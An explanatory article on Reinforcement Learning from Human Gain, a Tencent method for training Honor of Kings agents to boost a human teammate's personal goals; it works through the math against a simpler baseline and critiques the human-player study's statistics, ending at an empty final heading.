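# Positive Human Gain: training Honor of Kings agents to improve a human teammate's experience

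## The game, its AI players and what people want from a match

Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG) trains a game-playing program, called an agent, to help a human teammate reach their own goals as well as to win. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent built it for Honor of Kings, a team battle game for mobile phones. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) took an agent that plays only to win and trained it further to improve the human's results beyond what they would achieve with the original agent. Thirty people played alongside both versions. With the retrained agents, they did better on four personal goals and rated the matches higher, but won slightly less often.

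### Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), a game in which two teams fight to destroy each other's base. In the standard mode, each team has five players, and each player controls one hero, a character with its own skills, from a pool of more than 100. Three lanes connect the two bases. Defensive towers called turrets guard the lanes, and groups of computer-controlled soldiers called minions march along them. Four jungle areas between the lanes contain monsters that belong to neither side.

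Killing minions, monsters and enemy heroes brings gold and experience, which make a hero stronger. Some monsters also give their killer a temporary boost called a "buff". The red and blue buffs are common, while the large monsters called the Tyrant and the Overlord give bigger rewards. A team wins by destroying the crystal in the enemy base. A match in the RLHG experiments took 10 to 20 minutes.

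Players steer their hero with a wheel at the bottom left of the screen and trigger skills with buttons at the bottom right. They see the hero's surroundings up close and the whole battlefield on a small map in the corner. Researchers on the game divide play into micro-operations, such as dodging an attack or landing several skills in a row, and macro-strategy, such as crossing the map to support a teammate. This distinction matters for human-agent teams because an agent can excel at micro-operations and still confuse its teammates with its macro-strategy.

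According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), Honor of Kings is simpler than Dota 2, the computer game that OpenAI's agents mastered in 2019, because its map is smaller, its heroes have fewer skills and its matches are usually shorter. But its 113 heroes still allow about 1.56 × 10¹⁶ ways to fill the two teams. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts the size of the game's state and action space at around 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰, compared with at most 10³⁶⁰ for the board game Go.

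### Policy, return, value and advantage

In reinforcement learning a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. Its return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counted less. If the next rewards are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

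where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. In Tencent's agent for one-against-one matches, the subject of *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the discount gave future rewards a half-life of about 46 seconds: a point due in 46 seconds counts for half a point now.

The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it on average. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus a reference level for the situation, normally its value.

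Suppose that only kills earn points, 1 each. An agent in a lane spots a wounded enemy hero. If it chases, it gets the kill 46 seconds later, for a return of 0.5. If it holds back, its return averages 0.1, because kills then come much later or never. The present policy chases half of the time, so the value of the situation is 0.3. Chasing has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, and holding back has an advantage of −0.2. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, so the agent will chase more often. Which actions count as good depends on the reference level, here 0.3, and RLHG changes that level for the rewards that concern the human.

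### Wukong and JueWu-SL

RLHG uses two older Tencent agents. Wukong plays to win, and RLHG both starts from it and competes against it. JueWu-SL imitates people and stands in for the human during training and in simulated tests.

Wukong learned by self-play, with copies of the agent on both sides. Training a new agent on random combinations of heroes was very slow, so its developers worked in stages. They first trained separate models on fixed line-ups, then trained one larger model to reproduce the decisions of all of them, and finally had that model practice with random line-ups from a pool of 40 heroes. Training took about 336 hours on 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs. In early 2020, Wukong won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams. For five days that May, Tencent opened it to players from around the highest rank, and it won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%. According to *Towards Playing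 Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wukong's team seldom used the opening that human teams favor, with set kinds of hero in each lane, and one professional coach called its way of sharing out resources "a bit weird but effective".

In *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained JueWu-SL by supervised learning, in which a network learns from recorded situations to predict what the person did next. It never practiced against itself. The recordings came from the top 1% of players, about 120,000 games for each hero, excluding games in which those players did poorly. The network predicts where on the map the player is heading as well as the next action, so it learns human macro-strategy as well as moment-to-moment control. JueWu-SL won eight of ten matches against a team of top-ranked players from Sichuan province.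 It lost two in a row when the humans invaded its jungle early, then won the remaining four after the developers retrained it on jungle fights. When it controlled one hero alongside four skilled humans, against five others of the same rank, its team won 70% of 40 matches. Ye and colleagues attribute this result to its human training data.

Gao and colleagues rate both agents at the level of the top 1% of players. That rating looks too low for Wukong, given the 97.7%, and they write in their appendix that it "can easily beat" high-level players. JueWu-SL also easily beat players who had only just entered the top 1%. For the matches with real people, the researchers lengthened the agents' reaction times to bring them closer to those of strong humans. Even so, RLHG starts with an agent that needs little help from its human teammate to win, which is a large part of the problem.

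### Letting people give commands

Tencent's team had already tried to make such agents better partners by giving them a way to communicate. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that existing agents played badly with humans because their macro-strategy differed from people's and neither side could tell the other its plans. They introduced the "meta-command", a message that says where to go, what to do there and how long to keep doing it, such as "Come and kill the dragon". Human players already send such messages by dragging a signal button onto the minimap. The system converted each signal into one of 144 map squares with a 20-second time limit, and it showed the agents' own plans to the humans in the same form. Another network, the selector, estimated the value of each available command and chose one for each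 agent to follow.

Thirty experienced players tested the command-taking agents against a fixed team of five agents as strong as Wukong. A team of one top-1% player and four agents won 42% of its matches when the agents ignored commands and 54% when they could follow them. For players from the top 30%, the rate rose from 23% to 37%. Agents that obeyed a random command did worse than agents that obeyed none, so the gain came from choosing well which command to follow. With three humans and two agents, the rates fell to 8% and 18%, but that drop is weak evidence about cooperation because each human replaced a stronger agent.

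Participants also preferred the agents that took commands. But the selector learned how valuable a command was from the same game rewards used to train the agents to win. A player who wanted a particular monster for personal reasons could ask for help, and the agents would come if the trip seemed likely to help the team win.

### The coin behind the obstacle

In their 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues call agents of this kind "self-centered" because their training counts only the task reward, even when they play beside a human. They illustrate the problem with a toy case in which an agent and a human must together collect one coin. The two stand on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can push or pull. The agent can push the obstacle to the human's side, walk through and take the coin, which earns a task reward of 1 but gains the human nothing. If it instead pulls the obstacle toward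 itself, the human can walk up and take the coin. The task reward is still 1, and the human's experience also scores 1.

An agent trained on the task reward alone has no incentive to prefer either course, because that reward doesn't include the human's benefit. A natural remedy is to add a second reward for it.

In the toy case, the agent can help without giving anything up, but in a real match, an agent that escorts a teammate leaves some other part of the map undefended. The paper also relies on a 2015 study by Martin Cerny, in which players reported enjoying a game more when their computer-controlled companion behaved like a sidekick. The study supports the general idea but doesn't show what a sidekick should do in Honor of Kings.

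### Thirty players and eight goals

The researchers surveyed 30 experienced players about what they want from a match. The game's provider recruited these players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%, who also tested the agents later. The survey listed eight goals: victory, a high MVP ("most valuable player") score, more highlights, more kills, few deaths, high participation, more resources, and more visible information about the enemy. The MVP score rates one player's performance in the match, and highlights are multiple kills in quick succession. Each person could vote for up to five goals and add others.

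A high MVP score ranked first among the things people wanted from a match, followed by victory, high participation, more highlights and more resources. Kills, deaths and visible information came next. The researchers left victory to the agent's existing task reward and used the other four of the top five as the human goals.

Each vote in the survey means only that a player included a goal in their list of five, so first place doesn't show that players care about that goal most. A player who would give up any MVP score for a win could have voted for both. The survey is decent evidence that experienced players want personal success as well as victory, but it doesn't measure how many wins they would trade for it.

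### From votes to points

The researchers then turned the four goals into a human reward, made up of points that the training system counts during the match. They chose the weights themselves, since the votes determined only which goals to include. The table lists these weights next to those in the agent's own task reward.

| Human goal | What earns the points | Weight in the human reward | Weight in the agent's task reward |
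|---|---|---|---|
| High MVP score | Killing an enemy hero | +1 | +1 |
| | Being killed | −1 | −1 |
| | Assisting in a kill | +1 | +1 |
| | Attacking enemy heroes | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| | The hero's health (to the fourth power) | +3 | +3 |
| High participation | Share of players taking part in the team fight | +1 | no such item |
| More highlights | A double, triple, quadruple or quintuple kill | +2 | no such item |
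| More resources | Getting a red or blue buff | +1 | no such item |
| | Getting a health cake (an item that restores health) | +1 | no such item |

The human reward gives the five combat items the same weights as the task reward does, but counts them for the human's hero instead of the agent's. Kills and deaths were not selected as goals in the survey, but they are included here as components of the MVP score. The human reward leaves out the task reward's many other items, including gold, turrets and the 4 points for destroying the enemy base.

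Judging by the weights alone, the combat items give the agent a reason to fight where the human is fighting, but no reason to leave the kill to the human. A kill and an assist are each worth 1 point, so when both heroes wound an enemy, the total is the same whichever of them lands the last blow. The highlight item does give the agent a reason to leave kills to the human, because only the human's own kills count toward it. The item is large enough that a double kill brings the human's hero 4 points, 2 for the kills and 2 for the highlight, which at face value equals the agent's 4 points for destroying the enemy base.

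In this work, "experience" means reaching these goals, as measured by the points. The reward has no term for enjoyment, surprise or the sense of having earned a win, and the researchers measured players' feelings separately, with ratings after each match. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the work "does not aim to define or infer human goals accurately". They mention that a system could learn less obvious goals from people's feedback, but here they take the list as given and assume that every player wants the same four things in the same proportions.

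Crediting the points to the human's hero also creates a problem that doesn't arise in the coin example, where the human cannot reach the coin without the agent. A good Honor of Kings player gets kills, buffs and highlights unaided. Simply adding up the human's points would reward the agent for all of them, including those the human earned while the agent was on the other side of the map. RLHG therefore subtracts what the human could have expected to earn anyway.

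## How the agent is trained on the gain it brings to a human teammate

### Adding the human reward directly

The simplest way to train a helpful agent is to add the human's points to the agent's own. Gao and colleagues built an agent of this kind, called Human Reward Enhancement (HRE), to compare with RLHG. It starts as a copy of Wukong and trains further in matches beside JueWu-SL, the program that stands in for the human. Its objective is

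J = V + α·Vᴴ

where V is the task return that the agents can expect, Vᴴ is the return that the human can expect from the human reward, and α sets how much the human's points count.

During training, each action receives a combined advantage, the task advantage plus α times the human advantage:

A(s, a) + α·Aᴴ(s, a), where Aᴴ(s, a) = Qᴴ(s, a) − Vᴴ(s)

Here, s is the situation and a is the agent's action. Qᴴ(s, a) is the human's expected return after that action. Vᴴ(s) is the average of Qᴴ over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how likely it is to take each one.

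Gao and colleagues object that HRE also rewards the agent for points the human earns alone, so the agent may learn useless behavior and lose its "autonomy", their term for its original ability to win. They call this the human-agent credit assignment problem. (Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions caused a reward.) Their example, from a conference poster, is an agent that follows the human around for the whole match. Trying to prevent this by reshaping the human reward would take expert knowledge of each game.

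### Human gain

RLHG changes what the human's return is measured against. It starts from the human primitive value, V₀(s), which is the return the human can expect from situation s when playing beside the original Wukong. The human gain of an action is the human's expected return after it, minus that value:

Δ(s, a) = Qᴴ(s, a) − V₀(s)

Gao and colleagues call an action with a positive gain "effective enhancement" and any other action "invalid enhancement". The expected positive gain, Δ⁺(s), is the average gain over the effective actions alone, again weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. RLHG then uses the difference between the two as its human advantage:

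Âᴴ(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − Δ⁺(s)

The combined advantage becomes A + α·Âᴴ, and the task part stays as it was.

We can use invented numbers to compare how the two methods rate the same actions. Suppose the human could expect 4.0 points when playing with the original Wukong, and the agent now picks among four actions with equal probability.

| Agent's action | Human's expected return | Human gain | HRE's human advantage | RLHG's human advantage |
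|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escort the human into a fight | 5.0 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Leave a buff for the human | 4.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Fight in another lane | 4.0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Take the buff itself | 3.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.6 |

HRE subtracts the average of all four returns, 4.2, from each return. RLHG instead subtracts the expected positive gain from every gain. Escorting and leaving the buff have positive gains of 1.0 and 0.6, so the expected positive gain is 0.8.

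These numbers are a reason to doubt the objection to HRE. Fighting in another lane leaves the human as well off as the original Wukong would, and HRE gives that action a negative advantage. The 4.0 points the human would have earned anyway are in every action's return and in the average, so they cancel out when the average is subtracted. HRE would reward an agent for matching Wukong only if the agent's current policy had become worse for the human than Wukong's.

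RLHG gives a negative advantage to leaving the buff, even though that action helps the human, because it compares the action with the average helpful action. This is a higher standard than the average action.

### The two stages of training

In Stage I, Wukong stays frozen and plays alongside JueWu-SL while a new network learns to predict the human's return. Training reduces the network's temporal-difference error, which is the difference between its prediction at one moment and the sum of the points received next and its discounted prediction a moment later. Once the predictions settle, this network supplies the human primitive value.

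Stage II freezes the primitive value network and trains the agent. The policy and the task value network start as copies of Wukong's, and a new gain network learns the expected positive gain. Each round runs as follows:

1. The agents play with JueWu-SL, and the system records the task return G and the human return Gᴴ.
2. It computes the task advantage, G minus the task value network's prediction.
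3. It computes the human gain, Gᴴ minus the primitive value.
4. It subtracts the gain network's prediction from the human gain to get the human advantage.
5. It updates the policy with the task advantage plus α times the human advantage, and updates the task value network with G.
6. If the human gain was positive, it also updates the gain network. Otherwise it leaves that network alone.

The test in step 6 uses the return from one stretch of play, whereas the definition of an effective action uses the expected return. The test can therefore mistake luck for help from the agent. Suppose that when the agent fights in another lane, the human's return is 6.0 half of the time, because of a kill the human makes alone, and 2.0 the other half. The average is still 4.0 and the true gain is still zero, but the gain network is trained on the lucky half as if the agent had brought a gain of 2.0. In the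 example, this would raise the estimated expected positive gain from 0.8 to 1.04. The method therefore separates the human's own contribution from the agent's on average, but not in the individual samples the system learns from.

### How the network takes account of the human

The agent has no access to the human's policy, so it has to infer the human's intentions from play. A long short-term memory (LSTM) module, a network that carries information forward from one step to the next, compresses the human's recent history into a summary. The history includes the state of the heroes and monsters, the score, and the positions of obstacles, bushes and health cakes. The module has 4,096 units and a step size of 16.

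The primitive value network and the gain network both take the summary as input, and each makes separate predictions for the four human goals. The policy also takes the summary as input. To allow this, the researchers added units with random starting weights to one of Wukong's internal layers, so the agent kept what it had already learned.

JueWu-SL was the only stand-in for the human teammate during training. It played many heroes, but always with the same policy, learned from the top 1% of players. The LSTM module could learn to recognize what this teammate was doing, but it had little opportunity to learn how a cautious beginner differs from an aggressive expert.

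Training only on matches with the human model weakened the agent's ability to win, so Gao and colleagues made half of the matches agent-only. An input to the network, called the task gate, indicates the kind of match. Setting it to 1 turns helping behavior on, and setting it to 0 turns it off. The same network can therefore learn both styles of play, and its user can choose between them by setting the gate.

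The researchers set α to 2 after comparing several values. In matches where the gate is on, a human double kill therefore counts for 8 points in the combined objective, twice as much as destroying the enemy base, ignoring discounting and the task reward's other items.

Stage I took 12 hours and Stage II took 40, both on 288 Nvidia V100 GPUs and 49,600 CPU cores. The total was about 15,000 GPU-hours, roughly a seventh of the 107,520 used to train Wukong, ignoring differences between the GPUs. HRE had the same network structure, human reward, mix of matches and training resources as RLHG, and the stated difference is that RLHG models human gain.

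### Both methods have the same expected gradient

That difference is smaller than it looks. Writing out RLHG's human advantage in full gives

Âᴴ(s, a) = Qᴴ(s, a) − [V₀(s) + Δ⁺(s)]

The part in brackets is the average human return over the effective actions, which is 4.8 in the example. HRE instead subtracts Vᴴ(s), which is 4.2. Both methods start from the same human return, so their results differ by 0.6 for each of the four actions.

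A quantity subtracted in this way is known as a baseline, and a standard result shows that it has no effect on the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the action. Both methods adjust the policy along the policy gradient, the direction of change in the network's weights that raises the expected return fastest. To estimate it, they multiply the advantage of each action they try by ∇log π(a|s), the direction that makes that action more likely. Subtracting a baseline b(s) changes the expected update by

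−b(s) · Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = −b(s) · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove that any function of what happened before the action can serve as a baseline without biasing the estimate. RLHG's reference level is such a function.

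An action's probability also changes when the agent tries other actions, which is why the result can hold even though HRE gives leaving the buff +0.4 and RLHG gives it −0.2. Suppose the network scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. With four equally likely actions, trying one with advantage x changes its score by 0.75x and each other score by −0.25x. The table shows how the score for leaving the buff changes.

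| Action the agent tries | Change under HRE | Change under RLHG |
|---|---|---|
| Escort the human into a fight | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Leave a buff for the human | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Fight in another lane | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Take the buff itself | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Average | +0.10 | +0.10 |

RLHG lowers the score when the agent leaves the buff, but pushes it up further when the agent does something worse. On average, both methods raise the score by 0.10, and their averages for the other three actions also match.

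As printed, Gao and colleagues' formulas give HRE and RLHG the same expected gradient, though they don't make this comparison themselves. Even a badly wrong primitive value wouldn't change that gradient. Gao and colleagues say HRE won far fewer matches in their tests because it also learns from points the human earned alone, while RLHG learns only effective help. Since the expected gradients are the same, this difference can't by itself explain the result.

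A filter on the policy update would change this result. In the preprint, Gao and colleagues mention a switch that removes samples without a positive gain from the updates to both the policy and the gain network. But neither the policy formula nor the step-by-step algorithm applies this switch to the policy, and in the text of the ICLR conference version, Gao and colleagues mention it only for the gain network.

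If the training code did filter the policy update, the filter would not clearly help. In the example, only escorting (advantage +0.2) and leaving the buff (advantage −0.2) would still count. The average update would raise the score for escorting by 0.05, lower the score for leaving the buff by 0.05, and not change the other two scores. The agent would learn to leave fewer buffs for the human, and it would get no signal from the human reward to stop taking them.

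### What could still separate them in practice

Real training estimates the expected gradient from a limited number of matches, and the choice of baseline can then matter a great deal. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, trained a simple program to choose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines, one too low and one too high by the same amount, so that the updates were equally noisy. Some of the 15 runs with the low baseline settled on the second-best action, while every run with the high baseline found the best one, though sometimes more slowly.

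When the baseline is low, most advantages are positive, so the program tends to repeat whatever it has just tried. Raising the baseline makes more of them negative, which keeps the program exploring. RLHG's baseline can't be lower than HRE's when both estimates are accurate, because the average of the returns above a threshold is at least the average of all returns. In the example, HRE gives two of the four actions a positive advantage and RLHG only one. RLHG might therefore be slower to settle into a habit such as following the human everywhere.

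This explanation is plausible, but there are two reasons for caution. First, HRE's baseline, the average return, is also a good choice. It too led to the best action in Chung and colleagues' experiment, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that it does so reliably for one type of policy-gradient method, by making the updates less aggressive. Second, a higher baseline can add noise. In the worked example, the variance of the update to the four scores is 0.23 under HRE and 0.50 under RLHG.

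Clipping could also make the two methods train differently. Both use a form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from matches played by a slightly older version of the policy and limits how far each update can go. If an action's advantage is positive, PPO stops rewarding increases in its probability once the action is 20% more likely than it was under the older policy. If the advantage is negative, PPO stops rewarding decreases once the action is 20% less likely. A different baseline can flip the sign of the advantage and so change which limit applies. In the example, setting α to 2 turns the gap of 0.6 into 1.2 in the combined advantage.

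*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update once such limits apply. Han and Hu study language models, but the algebra is general. The direction of the effect is hard to predict for RLHG. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that under a different clipping rule, a higher baseline makes the policy more deterministic, the opposite of what Chung and colleagues observed without clipping.

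Errors in the learned values are another candidate, perhaps the most important. The agents estimate the return before a match ends, using generalized advantage estimation, which blends the points that arrive with the value network's predictions of later ones. With Wukong's settings (γ = 0.998 and λ = 0.95), the weight on observed points halves about every 13 decisions, and predictions make up the rest. As Schulman and colleagues show, this blending biases the gradient whenever the predictions are wrong, and the bias doesn't cancel as a baseline does.

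RLHG's primitive value network trains for 12 hours before the policy changes. The description of HRE has no such stage, so its human value network apparently has to learn while the policy is changing. Poor early predictions could then train the policy toward worse behavior. For RLHG, the paper doesn't specify which network predicts the later part of the human return. If the primitive value network does, its predictions assume that the human will be playing beside the old Wukong, and they leave out the help that the new agent will give later.

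An experiment could test these explanations by giving HRE the same 12-hour start or by adding a constant to its baseline. Without such an experiment, the comparison between HRE and RLHG can show that one trained agent is better, but not that measuring human gain is the reason.

### One human return for four agents

RLHG also doesn't address a credit assignment problem. Four agents play beside the human, and all four share a single human return. If one agent escorts the human to a double kill while another fights alone across the map, both receive the same human gain.

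*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by giving each agent its own baseline. A shared network estimates the team's return for every action an agent could have taken, holding its teammates' actions fixed. The agent's advantage is the estimated return for its actual action minus the average over those possible actions. In the double-kill example, the distant agent's advantage would be close to zero, since the human would have gotten the kills whichever minions the agent fought. In small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, this method clearly outperformed others that used a learned value network without such a baseline.

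RLHG's primitive value is calculated as if the original Wukong replaced all four agents for the rest of the match. RLHG can therefore measure how much the four agents together help the human, but not how much each one contributes.

The separate baselines also leave the expected gradient unchanged, but they remove noise caused by teammates' actions. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, subtracting an estimate of what the team would have achieved without a given agent has the same benefit. A baseline can therefore make a large practical difference without changing what the agents are trained to maximize. But RLHG subtracts the same amount for the agent that escorted the human and for the one across the map, so its baseline doesn't distinguish their contributions.

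## What the tests with simulated and real players found

### Ten thousand games with the human model

Gao and colleagues first tested their agents without people. Four copies of an agent teamed up with JueWu-SL, which stood in for the human player, against a fixed team of four Wukong agents and another JueWu-SL. Wukong, HRE and RLHG each played 10,000 games. In Wukong's games the two teams were identical, so it should have won about half.

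HRE and RLHG both improved the human model's results on all four human goals, and RLHG did best on most of them. Their win rates differed far more. RLHG won slightly less often than Wukong, while HRE won so much less often that the researchers left it out of the tests with people.

The researchers watched HRE play and saw it follow the human model for the whole game, which kept it close to team fights and multiple kills but made it much worse at winning. HRE also had the highest "follow rate", a measure of how often an agent follows the human. RLHG followed the human more than Wukong did, but the researchers judged that most of this following was useful. They based this on watching games, since the follow rate doesn't separate useful from useless following.

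The comparison may also be unfair to HRE. The researchers chose the weight on the human's points, α = 2, by comparing RLHG agents, and then trained HRE with the same value. A smaller α might have stopped HRE from following the human so closely. A fairer test would train both agents with several values of α and compare how much each helps the human at the same win rate.

### How much to help, and when

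Raising α in the RLHG agents improved results on the human goals but lowered the win rate. When α was too high, the win rate fell sharply and the human model's MVP score also fell, presumably because a hero on a losing team dies more and kills less. At α = 2, results on the human goals improved greatly with only a small drop in the win rate.

Changing α requires retraining the agent. Gao and colleagues also tested a way to adjust an already trained agent, using the task gate that turns helping on or off. During the match, Wukong's original value network gives a normalized estimate of how well the team is doing. The agent helps the human when this estimate is above a threshold ξ and otherwise plays to win. At ξ = 0 it always helps, and at ξ = 1 it never does. As the researchers raised the threshold, the win rate rose, but the human model did worse on its goals.

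The researchers suggest setting the threshold ξ to suit the player. But at any setting between the extremes, agents help when the team is doing well and stop when it is in trouble, which may be when players most want help. The researchers report the threshold's effect only for JueWu-SL, so it is unknown how people would react to a teammate that stops helping mid-match.

### Twenty matches each

The 30 players from the survey, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, then tested the agents. All had more than three years of experience. Each played 20 matches alongside four Wukong agents or four RLHG agents, in random order and without knowing which kind they had. Their opponents were again four Wukong agents and JueWu-SL. The researchers increased the agents' total reaction time from 193 to 320 milliseconds. Players received $5 a match, plus $2 for each win.

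After every match, players rated their teammates from 1 to 5 on four questions. For gaming experience and overall preference, a 3 meant "close to teaming up with human teammates". For help with personal goals, a 3 meant that the agents neither helped nor hindered.

The table shows the results. Parentheses contain standard deviations, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Top 1% with Wukong | Top 1% with RLHG | Top 30% with Wukong | Top 30% with RLHG |
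|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 (0.79) | 10.28 (0.75) | 7.44 (0.71) | 9.10 (0.61) |
| Highlights | 0.53 (0.21) | 0.87 (0.29) | 0.37 (0.35) | 0.75 (0.25) |
| Participation rate | 0.46 (0.11) | 0.58 (0.09) | 0.41 (0.11) | 0.59 (0.05) |
| Resources | 5.30 (2.87) | 6.28 (2.71) | 4.98 (2.73) | 5.80 (2.78) |
| Rating: reasonable behavior | 2.81 ± 0.21 | 4.06 ± 0.30 | 2.03 ± 0.31 | 3.60 ± 0.30 |
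| Rating: help with personal goals | 2.94 ± 0.21 | 4.14 ± 0.25 | 2.10 ± 0.40 | 3.50 ± 0.24 |
| Rating: gaming experience | 3.06 ± 0.27 | 4.22 ± 0.30 | 2.40 ± 0.41 | 4.01 ± 0.30 |
| Rating: overall preference | 3.06 ± 0.21 | 4.19 ± 0.29 | 2.65 ± 0.35 | 3.95 ± 0.28 |

### Better personal results

Both groups averaged higher on all four goals with RLHG than with Wukong. The top-30% players doubled their highlights, and the top-1% players got almost two thirds more. On all four goals, top-30% players with RLHG averaged better than top-1% players with Wukong. This may reflect the agents' help rather than better play, because a kill counts for the player even when an agent contributed most to it. The top-30% players with RLHG won only 30% of their matches, while the top-1% players with Wukong won 52%.

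Gao and colleagues call the improvement significant on all four goals. The printed figures support this for three of them. Highlights come in whole numbers, so an average of 0.53 per match implies a standard deviation across matches of at least 0.50. The printed standard deviation is 0.21, which probably measures how much the 15 players' averages differed. If the other standard deviations also measure differences between players' averages, the gains in MVP score, highlights and participation are each more than three standard errors in both groups. The gains in resources are less than one standard error, so they could easily be due to chance. This calculation treats the results with the two agents as if they came from different players. Comparing each player's own results with the two agents could give a clearer answer.

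Both groups also rated RLHG higher than Wukong on every question, and none of the paired intervals overlap. Top-1% players rated the experience with Wukong about the same as with human teammates, while top-30% players rated it clearly lower. Both groups rated RLHG above 4. The top-30% players gave Wukong's help a score of 2.10, close to what the questionnaire defined as a slight hindrance. One participant wrote that Wukong agents often left them feeling "isolated and undervalued".

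According to the paper, the intervals were calculated over games, but they are too wide for that. If the matches were split evenly, each group gave each agent about 150 ratings. If 150 ratings between 1 and 5 average 2.10, their 95% interval can't be wider than ±0.29, but the printed one is ±0.40. Intervals based on 15 players' averages would fit better. They would also allow for repeated ratings from the same player, whereas intervals calculated over games would treat ten ratings from one person like ratings from ten people and so be too narrow.

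### Fewer wins

The win rates also fit an even split, with 150 matches per agent in each player group. The top-1% players would then have won 78 matches with Wukong and 70 with RLHG, and the top-30% players 51 and 45. In total, that is 129 wins in 300 matches with Wukong (43.0%) and 115 in 300 with RLHG (38.3%). The difference is 4.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4, calculated from the printed figures on the assumption that the matches are independent. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance, since the 95% interval runs from a drop of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 3. Detecting a true drop of 4.7 points with 80% probability would have required about 1,700 matches with each agent.

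RLHG's win rate also fell in the simulated tests, where 10,000 games per agent reduced the margin of error to only about one point. This makes a real drop more likely than the human tests alone suggest. RLHG probably lowers the win rate, but the tests with people can't show by how much.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the better gaming experience outweighs the lower win rate. Players clearly liked the help, but the ratings don't establish that trade-off, because the researchers didn't ask whether players would accept the help knowing that it made them lose more often. If the true drop is 4.7 percentage points, someone who plays ten matches with each agent would win about half a match less with the one trained to help, which is too little to notice. They would also earn around nine cents less per match in bonuses.

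Winning can affect how people rate a teammate. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants who won a game with an AI teammate rated their trust in it at 3.36 on average, compared with 2.44 for those who lost or drew. Such an effect would lower RLHG's ratings only slightly. Even if a win added a full point to a rating, a drop of 4.7 percentage points in the win rate would lower the average by about 0.05.

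People's preference for the agent that won less is also unsurprising. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) studied 241 people playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. The team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked an AI teammate. The study also found evidence that agents should avoid moves that look irrational to people. Wukong may have made such moves in Honor of Kings. It can beat professional teams, but the top-30% players rated its behavior 2.03 out of 5 for reasonableness, its lowest rating on any question.

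### Two scenes from the matches

Gao and colleagues illustrate the difference between the agents with two scenes. In the first, the human goes to the top lane. Wukong ignores the move and the human achieves nothing there, whereas RLHG follows and assists, and the human gets a highlight. In the second, the human wants a monster. Wukong competes for it and takes it, while RLHG leaves it to the human.

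The researchers also plotted the gain network's predictions during both scenes. The predicted gain was positive while RLHG was helping, and it peaked when the human reached the goal. They take this as evidence that the gain network guided the agent toward useful help. But the network takes the absolute value of its output, so its predictions can never be negative, and a positive one isn't evidence that the agent was helping. The timing of the peak is more informative because it shows that the network responded to events that mattered for the human's goals.

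The two scenes make the averages easier to picture. Leaving a monster alone, for example, is help that a purely self-centered agent has little incentive to give. But the researchers picked these scenes from hundreds of matches, so they don't establish how often RLHG helped in these ways or how often it followed a player without being useful.

### What players expected

Before the tests, the researchers told all participants that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, which the tutorial explained. Expectations like this can change how people experience a game. In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) had 21 people play two sessions of the survival game Don't Starve and told them that the game would adapt to their skill in one of them. The game didn't adapt in either session, but players reported more immersion in the "adaptive" one,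 with an average score of 119.9 against 111.9. A second experiment, with 40 people in two separate groups, found a similar difference.

The effect doesn't always appear. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 people an ordinary computer mouse and told them that AI was assisting it in two of three rounds. Participants expected to do better in those rounds, but their pointing performance didn't change, and afterward they rated the mouse's usability and their own workload about the same as in the round without the supposed AI.

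The design of the Honor of Kings tests partly guards against the promise of help itself raising one agent's ratings over the other's. Denisova and Cairns made their claim about only one version of the game, but the promise in Honor of Kings covered both agents, and players didn't know which one they had. A general boost from the promise should therefore have raised both sets of ratings.

The promise of help could still have widened the gap. Players who expect help may rate an agent lower for not giving it, and Wukong rarely gave it. A neutral introduction would have removed this problem. Many players could probably also tell the agents apart after a few matches, since an agent that escorts them or walks away from a monster is easy to recognize. Expectations alone probably couldn't double the top-30% players' highlights, so the objective results are more reliable here than the ratings.

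### Missing comparisons

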